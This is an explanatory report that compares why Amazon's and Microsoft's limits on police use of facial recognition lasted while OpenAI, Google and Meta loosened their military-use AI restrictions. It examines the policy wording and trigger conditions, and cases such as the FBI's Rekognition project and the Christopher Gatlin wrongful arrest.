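# Why the facial recognition moratoria lasted while later AI military bans were reversed

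## The two sets of restrictions and the question they raise

Technology companies sometimes adopt use restrictions, which are rules against supplying a product to certain customers or for certain purposes even when the sale would be legal. In June 2020 IBM, Amazon and Microsoft, all American companies, restricted their facial recognition software within four days of one another, during mass protests against the US police. Amazon's and Microsoft's limits on police use are still in their terms. Between January 2024 and February 2025 OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Meta and Google each loosened or removed their restrictions on the military use of artificial intelligence. The question is why the limits on police use lasted when the military restrictions did not.

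### What facial recognition does

Facial recognition software converts a picture of a face into a list of numbers, compares it with the list for another face, and reports a match if the two are close enough. People use it for two different jobs. One-to-one verification checks a face against a single stored picture, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. One-to-many search compares one face, often a stranger's, with every face in a database to find the most likely matches.

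Police investigators with a picture of an unknown suspect have to search a database, and each comparison in the search is another chance for a false match. If the software wrongly matched two strangers once in every 100,000 comparisons (an invented figure), a thief could rarely unlock a stolen phone with their own face. But Biometric Update's *Amazon Rekognition faces scrutiny in false arrest lawsuit* repeats a Washington Post finding that the police system in the St. Louis area searched more than 250,000 mug shots. At the invented error rate, each search of that database would turn up two or three wrong people on average, whether or not the culprit was in it.

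Amazon's Rekognition is an image-analysis service from its cloud computing arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWSInsider's *Amazon Slaps 1-Year Moratorium on Police Use of Facial Recognition Tech* (2020) quoted Amazon's website, which advertised the service for "user verification, people counting, and public safety use cases". Amazon's police moratorium covers only the service's face comparison function, which matches a face in one image against faces in others.

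### Principles, policies and contracts

A company can write a use restriction into a public principle, a usage policy or a contract. That choice determines who can later remove the restriction.

In its 2018 AI principles, Google promised "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development", and a few lines later expressed "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time". Google made these commitments to the public, and no customer or regulator had signed them, so it could rewrite them without anyone's consent.

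A usage policy is a set of published rules that customers accept when they use a model or service. Such rules are ordinary commercial terms. AWS, for instance, forbids customers to use its services for internet-connected devices where a failure could lead to injury or death. The company that writes the policy can usually change it alone, sometimes without an announcement. OpenAI removed its ban on military use without announcing it, as The Intercept reported in January 2024 in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*.

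A negotiated contract is harder to change than a published policy, since both sides must ordinarily agree, and it can be looser or stricter than that policy. Under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud deal that Israel awarded to Amazon and Google in 2021, the two companies reportedly may not cut off Israeli government or military customers on their own initiative, even when a customer's use conflicts with their standard terms. Biometric Update's *Amazon’s facial recognition safeguards face questions over Israeli military surveillance* draws this from an earlier Guardian investigation of Israeli government documents. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its Pentagon contracts are stricter than its published policy, ruling out mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous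 weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Outsiders can rarely check such claims. The Intercept had to sue for the records behind *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026).

### The events

Google acted first, publishing its AI principles on 7 June 2018 after thousands of employees had petitioned against Project Maven, a Pentagon project for analysing drone footage (Kelleher, 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*). Google ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance, but said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

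The facial recognition decisions followed two years later, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer. IBM went furthest because it withdrew a product, while Amazon and Microsoft refused to sell to one class of customer, so "exit" describes IBM's step better than "moratorium". IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote in a letter to Congress that the company "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software" (quoted in Notre Dame Technology Ethics Center, *Why IBM Decided to Halt All Facial Recognition Development*). Meyer (2020), in *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*, called it the boldest move yet by a big technology firm.

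Amazon's two-paragraph announcement, *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*, came two days after IBM's. The company barred the police for a year but kept access open for organisations that look for trafficking victims and missing children. The next day Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that his company would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until the country had a national law to govern it. Vanian (2020) reported in *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police* that, by Smith's account, Microsoft had no such sales at the time.

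Smith had named a trigger condition, an event that would end the restriction. Amazon had only hoped that Congress would legislate within the year. Congress did not, and on 18 May 2021 Amazon extended its moratorium "until further notice" without giving a reason (Dastin, 2021, *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software*). The American Civil Liberties Union responded in a statement the same day (ACLU, 2021).

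OpenAI and Google changed their military restrictions by deleting the restrictive wording, whereas Meta kept its wording and exempted named customers. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024) announced that US defence and national-security agencies and their contractors could now use Llama, Meta's family of language models that developers can use for free. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (2024) dated the announcement to 4 November. Mobile World Live pointed out that Meta's terms still prohibited military, warfare and espionage uses. Google's deletion came three months later, and Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) identified the deleted wording.

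| Date | Company | What the company restricted or released, and for whom | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 June 2018 | Google | Ruled out AI for weapons, and for surveillance that violates international norms, whoever the customer | Kelleher; Google |
| 8 June 2020 | IBM | Stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition to all customers | Notre Dame Technology Ethics Center |
| 10 June 2020 | Amazon | Barred police from its facial recognition for one year | Amazon; AWSInsider |
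| 11 June 2020 | Microsoft | Refused to sell facial recognition to US police departments before a national law | Vanian |
| 18 May 2021 | Amazon | Extended the police moratorium with no end date | Dastin; ACLU |
| 10 January 2024 | OpenAI | Dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses for all customers; kept a ban on weapons | The Intercept |
| 4 November 2024 | Meta | Opened Llama to US defence and security agencies and their contractors; kept the military ban for other users | Bloomberg Law; Mobile World Live |
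| 4 February 2025 | Google | Removed its pledges on weapons and surveillance, for all customers | Fortune |

### Whether the contrast is real

In the table the police restrictions look sturdy and the military ones flimsy. That premise needs testing before anyone tries to explain it.

The moratoria apply to a narrow class of buyers. Amazon told Computer Weekly that its moratorium covers police departments' use of face comparison "in connection with criminal investigations", and it denied having relaxed the rule. Police may still use face comparison to find missing persons, and, as Biometric Update observed, the clause does not expressly cover military intelligence units. Microsoft pledged to stay out of a market in which it had no sales. The St. Louis case, now before a US court, concerns whether even these narrow limits held in practice.

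The military restrictions did not all disappear either. OpenAI still prohibited customers from using its service to develop or use weapons. Meta's ban stayed in force for everyone outside the exempted group. Only Google deleted its whole list of forbidden applications, and it still committed in *Responsible AI* to staying consistent with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" and pointed to the prohibitions in its product policies and terms of use.

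Amazon's moratorium has not yet lasted as long as Google's pledges on weapons and surveillance, which stood for almost six years and eight months. It will not match that duration until February 2027. In 2024 both were still in place, and Google's pledges were older.

These corrections leave a smaller contrast than the one in the headlines, but it still needs explaining. Amazon made its one-year measure open-ended and Microsoft has kept its limit, while three companies weakened their military restrictions within about thirteen months.

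### Candidate explanations

IBM, Amazon and Microsoft stepped back from police facial recognition in 2020. Four years later, Clegg listed IBM, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft among fourteen companies helping Meta bring Llama to US government agencies, including for national-security work. The police restrictions therefore lasted for a more specific reason than a general reluctance to arm the state.

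The obvious explanation is forgone revenue, the income a company gives up by keeping a restriction, including income from later contracts it could no longer win. If forgone revenue decides which restrictions last, companies should keep the ones that cost them little and drop the expensive ones. Microsoft fits this explanation well because it had no police sales to lose in 2020. Meta fits less well. It gives Llama away, so it did not gain licence fees by letting Lockheed Martin and Palantir use it, and any revenue explanation has to be indirect.

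Another possible explanation is reputational exposure, meaning how far staff, customers, investors and the public can see a use of the technology, blame the company and punish it. A wrongful arrest produces a named victim and a court file, while an analyst's use of a language model on a classified network usually leaves nothing the public can see. But Google's own employees made Project Maven, a military project, notorious, so the explanation cannot simply be that military work is less visible than police work. Reputational exposure works as an explanation only if Google's exposure fell between 2018 and 2025, or if Google came to care less about it.

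The companies themselves offer a national-security framing, in which supplying the military and intelligence services is a duty, or a need, in a competition between states. Clegg made this argument for Meta, and Google made a version of it in 2025. It would explain the contrast if it works for armies and not for police departments. However, Smith made a very similar argument on the day he announced Microsoft's moratorium in 2020. He warned that if all the responsible companies ceded the market to less scrupulous ones, this would not necessarily serve "the national interests". Microsoft adopted the restriction anyway. Since the argument was available in both cases but prevailed in only one, some other factor is needed to explain the difference. Executives may also have used the argument to justify decisions they had already made on other grounds.

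The customer's power to retaliate could be that factor. A police department that Amazon turns away can do little more than buy elsewhere, but the Pentagon can do much more. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* recounts how Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing without human control. The Pentagon demanded permission for every lawful use and branded the company a security risk, which a federal judge called retaliation. The litigation was still going in October 2026, when The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026) mentioned Anthropic's request for a rehearing before the full federal appeals court in Washington. OpenAI, Meta and Google had all changed their rules before this dispute began, so the dispute is evidence of what the Pentagon can do to a supplier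 but only weak evidence of what those three companies feared.

The last possible explanation, which may be underrated, is how the restriction was drafted. A narrow rule blocks few deals, so few people inside the company have reason to oppose it, and a rule that ends only when Congress passes a law can last indefinitely. OpenAI's "military and warfare" clause was broad enough to raise doubts about cybersecurity tools that the company wanted to build with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. But drafting cannot fully explain the outcomes either. Amazon wrote its moratorium to expire after a year, so if the text had decided the outcome, police would have regained access to Rekognition's face comparison in June 2021.

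These explanations overlap. A very large customer brings more revenue and has more power to punish, and a company trying to win a contract has a strong incentive to decide that it has a patriotic duty. The evidence for telling the explanations apart is a handful of cases and no experiment. Six companies made the decisions in the table, each chose its own restriction, and the police cases differ from the military ones in buyer, product, period and wording. With so many differences between the two groups, almost any of the five explanations will seem to fit. Comparisons that hold something fixed are more informative, such as Google in 2018 against Google in 2025, or Amazon's rules for a police department against its rules for an army that wants the same software.

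## What the policy texts say

If drafting helps explain which restrictions lasted, the evidence should be in their wording, most of which is public. The important points are how many sales a restriction blocks and what has to happen before it ends. The 2020 announcements are a poor guide to both, because Amazon and Microsoft each turned a press statement into contract language that is narrower than the statement in some places and broader in others.

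### Amazon

Amazon's 2020 announcement covered "police use of Amazon's facial recognition technology" without specifying which functions, police or purposes it meant. The binding version is clause 50.9.1 of the AWS Service Terms, which AWS customers accept. In the text dated 11 May 2026, AWS declares a moratorium on the use of Rekognition's face comparison feature "by police departments in connection with criminal investigations". This wording leaves out other Rekognition features, other users and other purposes. AWS had already described the moratorium in the same terms in Amazon's 2022 proxy statement, which the company sends shareholders before their annual vote.

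According to AWS's *Rekognition face matching*, the moratorium applies to two functions, CompareFaces and SearchFaces. CompareFaces matches a face in one picture against the faces in another. SearchFaces looks for a face in a stored collection, which is the one-to-many search that an investigator with an unknown suspect needs. Police may still use the rest of Rekognition, for example to detect whether a photograph contains a face. This gap is small because the danger of wrongful arrest comes from bad matches, and the moratorium covers the functions that produce matches.

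The moratorium's wording on buyers is a bigger problem, because AWS does not define "police departments". The neighbouring clause, 50.8, does define a "Law Enforcement Agency", as "a government entity whose primary purpose and responsibilities are criminal investigation, apprehension and prosecution". AWS therefore had a broad, defined term available but used a narrower, undefined one for the moratorium. The FBI is clearly a law enforcement agency, but Amazon told Computer Weekly that nothing in the Justice Department's disclosure about the FBI showed a violation. A county sheriff's office could argue either that it is a police department or that it is not. An army intelligence unit seems to fall outside both terms, since criminal investigation is not its main job.

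Amazon's clause also does not mention intermediaries. Microsoft forbids use "by or for" the police, while AWS's clause has only "by". If a software firm built Rekognition into its own product and ran searches for a police department, Amazon and the firm could disagree over whether the clause covers the arrangement. Amazon's clause is geographically broader, however, because it names no country, while Microsoft's police clause is limited to the United States.

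Amazon's June 2020 exception was for organisations such as Thorn, the International Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and Marinus Analytics. The exception in the service terms is for a purpose, helping to "identify or locate missing persons", and is open to anyone. A police department can therefore run face comparison in a missing-person case, but it would breach the moratorium if it ran the same search to find a burglar. Whether the search is allowed depends on the reason for it, which the department knows and Amazon may not.

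Clause 50.8 looks odd beside all this. It sets conditions for law enforcement agencies that use face comparison in criminal investigations, which is exactly what the next clause forbids police departments to do. There are four conditions:

- A trained person must examine the evidence independently before the agency takes any action that could affect someone's civil liberties.
- The agency must train its staff to operate the system and interpret its results.
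- It may not keep a specific person under sustained surveillance without an independent review, such as a court order, unless there is a threat of death or serious harm.
- It must publish a description of how it uses facial recognition.

Amazon's terms contain both conditions and a moratorium because the conditions came first. Amazon told shareholders in its 2022 proxy statement that AWS had revised its legal terms for law enforcement in early 2020, before the moratorium, after consulting police customers and civil society groups. Amazon was preparing to supply the police under conditions when the protests began. It then added the moratorium and left the conditions in place, and they still apply to agencies other than police departments.

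To reverse the moratorium, AWS would have to delete two sentences. Police departments would then fall under clause 50.8, which already contains the rules for selling to them.

Removing the moratorium would not be an unusual edit, because AWS revises its Service Terms routinely. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, logged versions dated 17 and 20 August 2026. In a document of 1,034 sentences, they differed only in the date and in a list of the services whose users AWS will defend against intellectual property claims. Difficulty in removing the moratorium therefore cannot be why it has lasted.

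### Microsoft

Microsoft's restriction has a longer paper trail, because the company has restated it in several documents with slightly different words.

Microsoft's moratorium began on 11 June 2020, when its president, Brad Smith, promised not to sell facial recognition software to US police departments until there was "a national law in place grounded in human rights that will govern this technology" (Los Angeles Times, *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police*, 2020). A week later, a reporter asked him about federal law enforcement, and he would not extend the promise. FedScoop's *Microsoft president won’t commit to moratorium on sale of facial recognition* reports his answer that Microsoft had no federal law enforcement customers for the technology and would not allow uses that put people's fundamental rights at risk, but that the federal government did a great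 deal besides law enforcement.

The ACLU had just published emails, obtained through a lawsuit, about Microsoft's efforts between September 2017 and December 2018 to sell its facial recognition to the Drug Enforcement Administration. The agency had tried the product but had not bought it as of November 2018. Microsoft had promised to stay out of a market where it had no customers, but had declined to extend that promise to the market that included the DEA, where it had recently been seeking customers.

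The same article suggests that military restrictions are not the only ones that can attract retaliation. On 12 June 2020 Richard Grenell, a former acting Director of National Intelligence, wrote on Twitter that the government should bar Microsoft from federal contracts because of its police moratorium. President Trump reposted him, though a repost falls far short of a formal exclusion. Smith dismissed it ("It was a tweet"), and Microsoft kept the restriction.

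In June 2022 Microsoft added a second restriction, a Limited Access policy that required every new customer, whatever their business, to apply before using facial recognition. Existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to get their particular use approved or lose the service. Face detection, which finds faces without identifying them, stayed open to everyone. Microsoft also withdrew from general use the functions meant to infer a person's emotional state, gender or age from a photograph.

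Microsoft's 2020 promise excluded only US police departments. From 2022 its approval system excluded everyone by default and admitted only the customers and uses Microsoft approved. By July 2025 only customers who worked directly with Microsoft's account teams could apply, and Microsoft kept the decision at its "sole discretion". The ban on US police departments remained absolute within this system. It had probably also become easier to keep, since a company that already vets every buyer of a product needs little extra effort to refuse one kind of buyer.

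Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service sells access to OpenAI's models, some of which can interpret photographs. On 2 May 2024 Microsoft added a clause about police use to the service's code of conduct. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Bans Police Use of AI Service for Facial Recognition* explains that an earlier version of the update left out the words "for facial recognition purposes", so it appeared to bar American police from the entire service. Microsoft added the missing words, which shows that it means the restriction to be narrow. A police department may use OpenAI's models through Microsoft to summarise case files, provided that it obeys the rest of the code, but may not use them to recognise faces.

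The code covers police outside the United States in only one situation. It bars law enforcement worldwide from using real-time facial recognition on mobile cameras, including body-worn and dashboard cameras, to identify people in uncontrolled settings. Microsoft had received a similar request before. According to Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*, the company reported in 2023 that it had turned down a Californian police department that wanted real-time recognition on body-worn cameras.

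By November 2024 the police clause in Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* was almost redundant, because the same document barred all users from identifying people by their faces, apart from some approved uses in media, entertainment and accessibility. The document referred to "a police department in the United States" in one line and "state or local police in the United States" in another.

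In February 2025 Microsoft merged three older codes into a single code of conduct for its business AI services, which it revised on 1 April 2025. Clause 18 of the revised code prohibits facial recognition "by or for a state or local police department in the United States", but does not cover federal agencies.

The 2025 wording spells out a gap that had been there from the start, so it is probably not a quiet retreat. Smith had refused to cover federal agencies within days of making the promise, and few people would call the FBI a police department anyway. Microsoft has not adopted the new wording consistently. Its June 2026 guidance on its Face service still has both versions on the same page.

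Federal agencies that fall outside clause 18 still face other restrictions. Clause 15 bars anyone from identifying people by their faces unless Microsoft has approved the customer for modified filtering or monitoring. Clause 17 prohibits real-time identification and persistent tracking without the person's consent, and clause 19 repeats the worldwide ban on mobile cameras.

Microsoft's guidance on its Face service lets government officials use identification to help prosecute or defend a suspect "who has already been apprehended", subject to legal authority and other conditions. Officials may also use it in life-threatening emergencies, to search for missing people, and to identify the dead or victims of crime. The list does not include searching a database for an unknown suspect, which is the ordinary investigative use, so a federal detective with a still from a shop camera would have no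 obvious approved use to apply under.

Microsoft's written policy is stricter than Amazon's in most respects. It restricts all facial recognition by state and local police, including one-to-one verification, and, unlike Amazon's, it makes no exception for finding missing persons. Its main weakness is the discretion it leaves Microsoft, which could approve a new kind of government customer without changing the policy's text, and outsiders might never find out.

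### IBM

IBM stated its restriction in a few sentences of a letter to Congress that was mostly about other things. The restriction was never a rule for customers, which makes it the hardest to define. ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality* quotes the letter's three policy areas: police reform, responsible use of technology, and broadening skills.

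The letter's key sentence, that IBM "no longer offers" general-purpose facial recognition, covers only what IBM offers to customers, and only off-the-shelf software that any customer can apply to their own task. It arguably excludes a system that IBM designed for one client under a bespoke contract, or a face-matching component inside a larger system. The Notre Dame Technology Ethics Center read the sentence more broadly, to mean that the company had halted all facial recognition development.

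In the introduction to the letter, reproduced in Bernoff's *IBM takes a stand on race and bias*, IBM said it had "sunset" these "software products". That is the industry's usual word for retiring a product line. The word fits with an Axios report, cited by ASIS International, that IBM would keep supporting clients who already had the technology.

In the letter, IBM also makes a broader statement that it "firmly opposes and will not condone" the use of any technology, including other companies' facial recognition, for mass surveillance, racial profiling or violations of basic human rights. But this describes an attitude, and it is hard to say what would breach it. Selling a face-matching system to a border agency would do so only if someone established that the agency was committing one of the listed abuses.

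IBM's exit covered more kinds of buyer than any other 2020 restriction, because shops and banks lost the product along with the police. It may also be the easiest to undo. Amazon would have to delete a clause, and journalists could compare the two versions. IBM could return to the business without deleting any text, either by launching a product or by taking on a client whose system did not count as general-purpose.

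### OpenAI, Google and Meta

The military restrictions covered far more activity than the police ones. Companies loosened them by either deleting the prohibition from the policy or keeping it and exempting named customers.

OpenAI deleted its ban on military use but kept its ban on weapons, in new wording. Until 10 January 2024, its usage policy prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" among the examples. The Intercept reported that the rewritten policy prohibited customers from harming themselves or others and gave developing or using weapons as an example.

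A ban on weapons restricts what a customer does with the model, so an army and a private company can both break it, whereas a ban on "military and warfare" comes close to excluding a type of customer. Read literally, it would have stopped a military hospital from using ChatGPT to draft its rotas. After OpenAI removed the phrase, armed forces had to follow the weapons rule like any other customer, and the dispute was then over what counts as using a weapon. If an analyst asks a model to summarise intelligence reports and a commander later picks a target from the summary, the policy does not make clear whether anyone has broken it.

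OpenAI has since put back a condition in the version of its usage policy that took effect on 29 October 2025, which prohibits "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". This is much closer to Microsoft's Limited Access system than to the original ban, because OpenAI decides whether to give a customer permission and the public need not see the request or the answer. The same version prohibits real-time biometric identification in public spaces for law enforcement, so OpenAI adopted a restriction on facial recognition even though it had dropped its military ban.

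Google went further and deleted the section of its 2018 principles on applications it would not "design or deploy". The four entries were technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", and anything whose purpose contravened international law and human rights.

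Google's 2018 list of AI applications it would not pursue was less absolute than its reputation. The entry on overall harm allowed Google to go ahead where it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The weapons entry depended on a technology's principal purpose, and software that sorts drone footage has many purposes. The surveillance entry relied on accepted norms, which governments disagree about. The list also covered only what Google itself would design or deploy, which left room to argue that Google kept its promise even if a customer built something harmful on rented Google computers.

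On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the whole section with general commitments to human oversight, due diligence and feedback. It kept the phrase "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" almost intact, but where contravening those principles had been a reason to refuse a project in 2018, oversight is now meant to help Google respect them. An outsider could at least have tried to show that a particular project broke the old wording, but it is hard to imagine what evidence would show that Google had broken the new wording.

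Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama prohibits uses related to "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", in a list of activities that could cause death or injury. Read literally, this is the broadest military clause of the three, since it also covers spying and civilian nuclear power. Clegg announced an exemption for US agencies and contractors in November 2024, but Meta left the clause unchanged.

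Meta soon confirmed a similar exception for Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence with the United States. In September 2025 it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea, along with NATO and European Union institutions. Meta announced each extension without removing the prohibition. The prohibition now applies mainly to armed forces outside the American alliance system, so it has become more like a rule about the user's alliances than a rule about a kind of use.

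The exemption is also specific to Llama. Meta issues a policy with each generation of the model, and it included the military clause again when it released Llama 4 in April 2025. If Meta released a model under a different name and licence, neither the ban nor the exemption would apply unless Meta wrote it into the new terms.

When OpenAI deleted its ban, any armed force eligible to be a customer benefited at once, and OpenAI did not have to announce the change. Meta kept its ban but made an exemption, which it had to announce because an agency cannot rely on an exemption it has never heard of. Anyone who reads only the military clause of Meta's policy would now wrongly conclude that the Pentagon may not use Llama.

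An exception included from the beginning may have helped Amazon's moratorium last. It let Amazon allow the most sympathetic police use of Rekognition, finding missing children, while keeping the rest of the moratorium. OpenAI's military category had no such exception. When OpenAI wanted to do cybersecurity work with a military agency, it could have added one or argued that the work was not really military, but it deleted the category. Broad wording creates pressure to change a policy, but it doesn't force a company to delete it. Meta's clause was at least as broad, and Meta made an exception instead.

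### The trigger condition and Congress

Amazon's original moratorium would have expired unless Amazon extended it, while Microsoft's policy denied police access unless Congress passed legislation. Congress often does nothing, so a restriction tied to federal legislation is likely to last a long time.

When Amazon wrote in June 2020 that Congress "appears ready to take on this challenge", it was probably referring to the Justice in Policing Act, a police reform bill that Democrats had introduced two days earlier. Among many other things, the bill restricted facial recognition on federal officers' body cameras. The House passed it that month and again in March 2021, but the Senate never did.

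Senators Ed Markey and Jeff Merkley introduced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act with House colleagues in June 2020, two weeks after Smith's promise. It would have stopped federal agencies from using facial recognition unless Congress specifically authorised them, and withheld some federal money from states and cities that did not adopt similar limits. Its sponsors reintroduced it in 2021 and 2023, and it returned in September 2026. The rival Facial Recognition Act, which Representative Ted Lieu and others introduced in 2022, would have let police search for a face with a judge's warrant in cases of serious violent crime. As of October 2026, Congress had passed neither bill.

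The bills would not all have affected Microsoft the same way. Lieu's bill resembles the kind of law that Smith wanted. In a Politico Live interview that FedScoop reported, Smith said Washington State's 2020 statute could be a model for other states and the federal government. That statute requires suppliers to allow testing of their products and requires police to get a warrant before using facial recognition in an investigation, except in emergencies. If a law like that took effect nationally, Microsoft could say that Congress had met its condition and start selling. The Moratorium Act might also count as a national law grounded in human rights, but it would shrink the market Microsoft was waiting to enter.

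The condition has also loosened over the years. Smith spoke of "a national law", but Microsoft's guidance of June 2026 describes the same announcement as a promise to wait until "strong regulation, grounded in human rights, has been enacted". The newer wording doesn't require the regulation to be national, and Microsoft would judge whether it is strong enough. A lawyer could argue that the Washington statute already meets this condition, at least for police in Washington, but Microsoft has kept the ban nationwide.

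Amazon's current service terms set no condition for ending its facial recognition moratorium. A company spokesperson told Computer Weekly that governments should regulate the technology and that Amazon would help if asked, but the terms don't make the moratorium depend on regulation.

The trigger condition does not explain the whole contrast, although none of the three military restrictions had one. Amazon's moratorium had no trigger either, yet it has outlived its own expiry date by more than five years. Google's 2018 list had no expiry date, so it too would still be in place if nobody had deleted it.

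A trigger condition can help a company keep a ban in place, but can't force it to. It gives the company a ready answer when a salesperson asks why they still can't sell to police, and it makes an early reversal embarrassing because anyone can check whether the required law exists. Google had no such public test. Microsoft did, but could still drop the condition without anyone else's agreement because it had set the condition itself.

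### The six restrictions side by side

| Company | Product | Buyer barred | Purpose barred | Exceptions | Trigger condition | Method of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | General-purpose facial recognition and analysis software | Everyone | All | Existing clients kept support; bespoke systems not mentioned | None | Exit, announced by letter |
| Amazon | Face comparison in Rekognition | Police departments | Criminal investigations | Missing persons | None; Amazon hoped for a federal law in 2020 | One-year limit made open-ended in 2021 |
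| Microsoft | Facial recognition in its cloud and AI services | US police departments ("state or local" in the 2025 code) | All facial recognition | None for those departments | A "national law" in 2020; "strong regulation" in the 2026 guidance | Kept and reworded; approval system added in 2022 |
| OpenAI | All its models and services | Everyone | "Military and warfare" until January 2024; weapons throughout | National-security uses that OpenAI approves, under the October 2025 policy | None | Deletion |
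| Google | AI that Google designs or deploys | Everyone | Weapons, some surveillance and two broader categories, until February 2025 | Other military work, such as cybersecurity and training | None | Deletion |
| Meta | Llama | Everyone outside the exempted group | Military, warfare, nuclear, espionage | US agencies and contractors from 2024; allied governments later | None | Exception |

The columns for buyer and purpose separate the two groups most clearly. Amazon and Microsoft each refused to sell one kind of product to one kind of customer. OpenAI, Google and Meta banned whole fields of activity for all customers, so they had many more potential deals to refuse. This difference fits the idea that narrow restrictions last because they cost little, but it fits other explanations equally well. The wording isn't evidence of motive, because a company that cared deeply about wrongful arrests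 might have written the same clause as one that had noticed how little it earned from the police.

Compliance is equally hard to verify. Anyone who sets up Microsoft's Face service has to agree in the online portal that it will not be used by or for a US police department. AWS told shareholders that it would suspend or cut off customers if it determined that they were breaking its rules. Both arrangements depend on customers telling the truth or the company finding out that they haven't.

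## Whether the facial recognition limits held in practice

Outsiders cannot inspect how police use Amazon's and Microsoft's services, so the evidence on compliance comes from a few cases that surfaced through a government inventory, a lawsuit, leaked documents and reporters' questions. A case is a breach only if the reported use took place and the company's rule covered it. Several of the most alarming uses fall outside the rules.

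### The FBI and the US Marshals Service

US federal agencies must publish an inventory of their uses of AI. In January 2024 FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool* reported a new entry in the Justice Department's inventory, "Amazon Rekognition – AWS – Project Tyr". The project was in its "initiation" phase, and the FBI planned to customise the software to find "nudity, weapons, explosives, and other identifying information" in images and videos it had lawfully acquired.

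The entry did not mention facial recognition, although "other identifying information" could include a face. Neither the Justice Department nor Amazon would tell FedScoop whether the FBI had access to Rekognition's face functions. Amazon said that many of the service's features have nothing to do with faces and that nothing in the entry showed a breach of the moratorium.

*Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* reports that Computer Weekly then asked Amazon more specific questions: whether the moratorium extended to federal agencies, whether Amazon had blocked the FBI from the functions that handle faces, and whether local police could reach those functions through the FBI. Amazon sent much the same statement and pointed to its terms of service, which did not answer any of the three questions.

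It matters which functions the FBI uses because Rekognition is a set of separate tools, and a customer needs permission to use each one. A request to label the objects in a picture returns "car" or "gun" and no information about anyone's face. The FBI could therefore search seized videos for weapons without comparing any faces, and the moratorium would not apply. If the FBI does compare faces, whether the moratorium applies depends on whether the FBI counts as a "police department", a term that AWS leaves undefined. The public record does not establish whether the moratorium was breached.

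Amazon's claim that it had not relaxed the moratorium is accurate if measured from the first version in its service terms. Computer Weekly checked archived copies of the terms and found no mention of the moratorium on 24 June 2020, two weeks after Amazon announced it. The clause appeared in copies from 26 June, already limited to criminal investigations. So Amazon narrowed its public promise within about sixteen days, and for most of that time the terms do not seem to have included it.

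A plan by the US Marshals Service, which handles federal prisoners and hunts fugitives, comes closer to what the moratorium restricts. FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows* reports the plan, which is listed in the Justice Department's 2025 inventory. Rekognition would index the faces in the service's prisoner records and search them for each new arrival, so that staff could spot duplicate files. Amazon forbids police departments to run this kind of one-to-many face search in criminal investigations. But checking whether a prisoner already has a file looks more like administration than investigation, and the Marshals, like the FBI, may not be a police department. The system had not been deployed, and AWS did not comment on whether the moratorium would cover it.

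The inventory is a poor way to find breaches. In the notes to its 2024 *AI Inventory*, the Department of Justice explained that its component agencies had reported their own uses and that it had withheld some information as sensitive to law enforcement. The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee complained in *Expand the AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) that the department's 2022 disclosure was one page long and listed a single FBI system.

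Later inventories are much longer, but they still have gaps. According to FedScoop's *FBI expands AI-powered biometric, facial recognition capabilities, inventory shows*, the three entries that the FBI clearly labelled as facial recognition all had deployment dates in 2025, although it had reportedly used the technology for years. The FBI also named the vendor for only one of its high-impact systems, so readers can't tell from the inventory whether any of the others use Rekognition.

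### The arrest of Christopher Gatlin

Amazon's moratorium forbids police from using Rekognition to search mug shots for an unknown suspect. A lawsuit in St. Louis alleges that detectives did this.

On 7 December 2020, two men beat a security guard on a train platform outside the city. He suffered a brain injury and remembered almost nothing. Months later, according to The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025), a detective took a still of a man in a hood and surgical mask from a blurry surveillance video and uploaded it to the region's mug shot search system. It returned several candidates, including Christopher Gatlin, a 29-year-old with no apparent ties to the scene.

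On 9 August 2021 officers showed the victim six photographs. He was leaning towards picking another man when an officer prompted him to think about complexion and headwear, and he then chose Gatlin. Police arrested Gatlin five days later. He spent about 17 months in jail according to Biometric Update, or 16 according to The Washington Post, which reports that part of that time was because he cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. In February 2024 a judge threw out the identification, and prosecutors dropped the charges the following month.

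According to published accounts, the search took place between the assault and the line-up. Amazon's moratorium was in force for that whole period, because it began six months before the assault and Amazon extended it in May 2021, before the first year ran out. Neither the police nor Amazon can therefore defend the search by saying it fell outside the moratorium.

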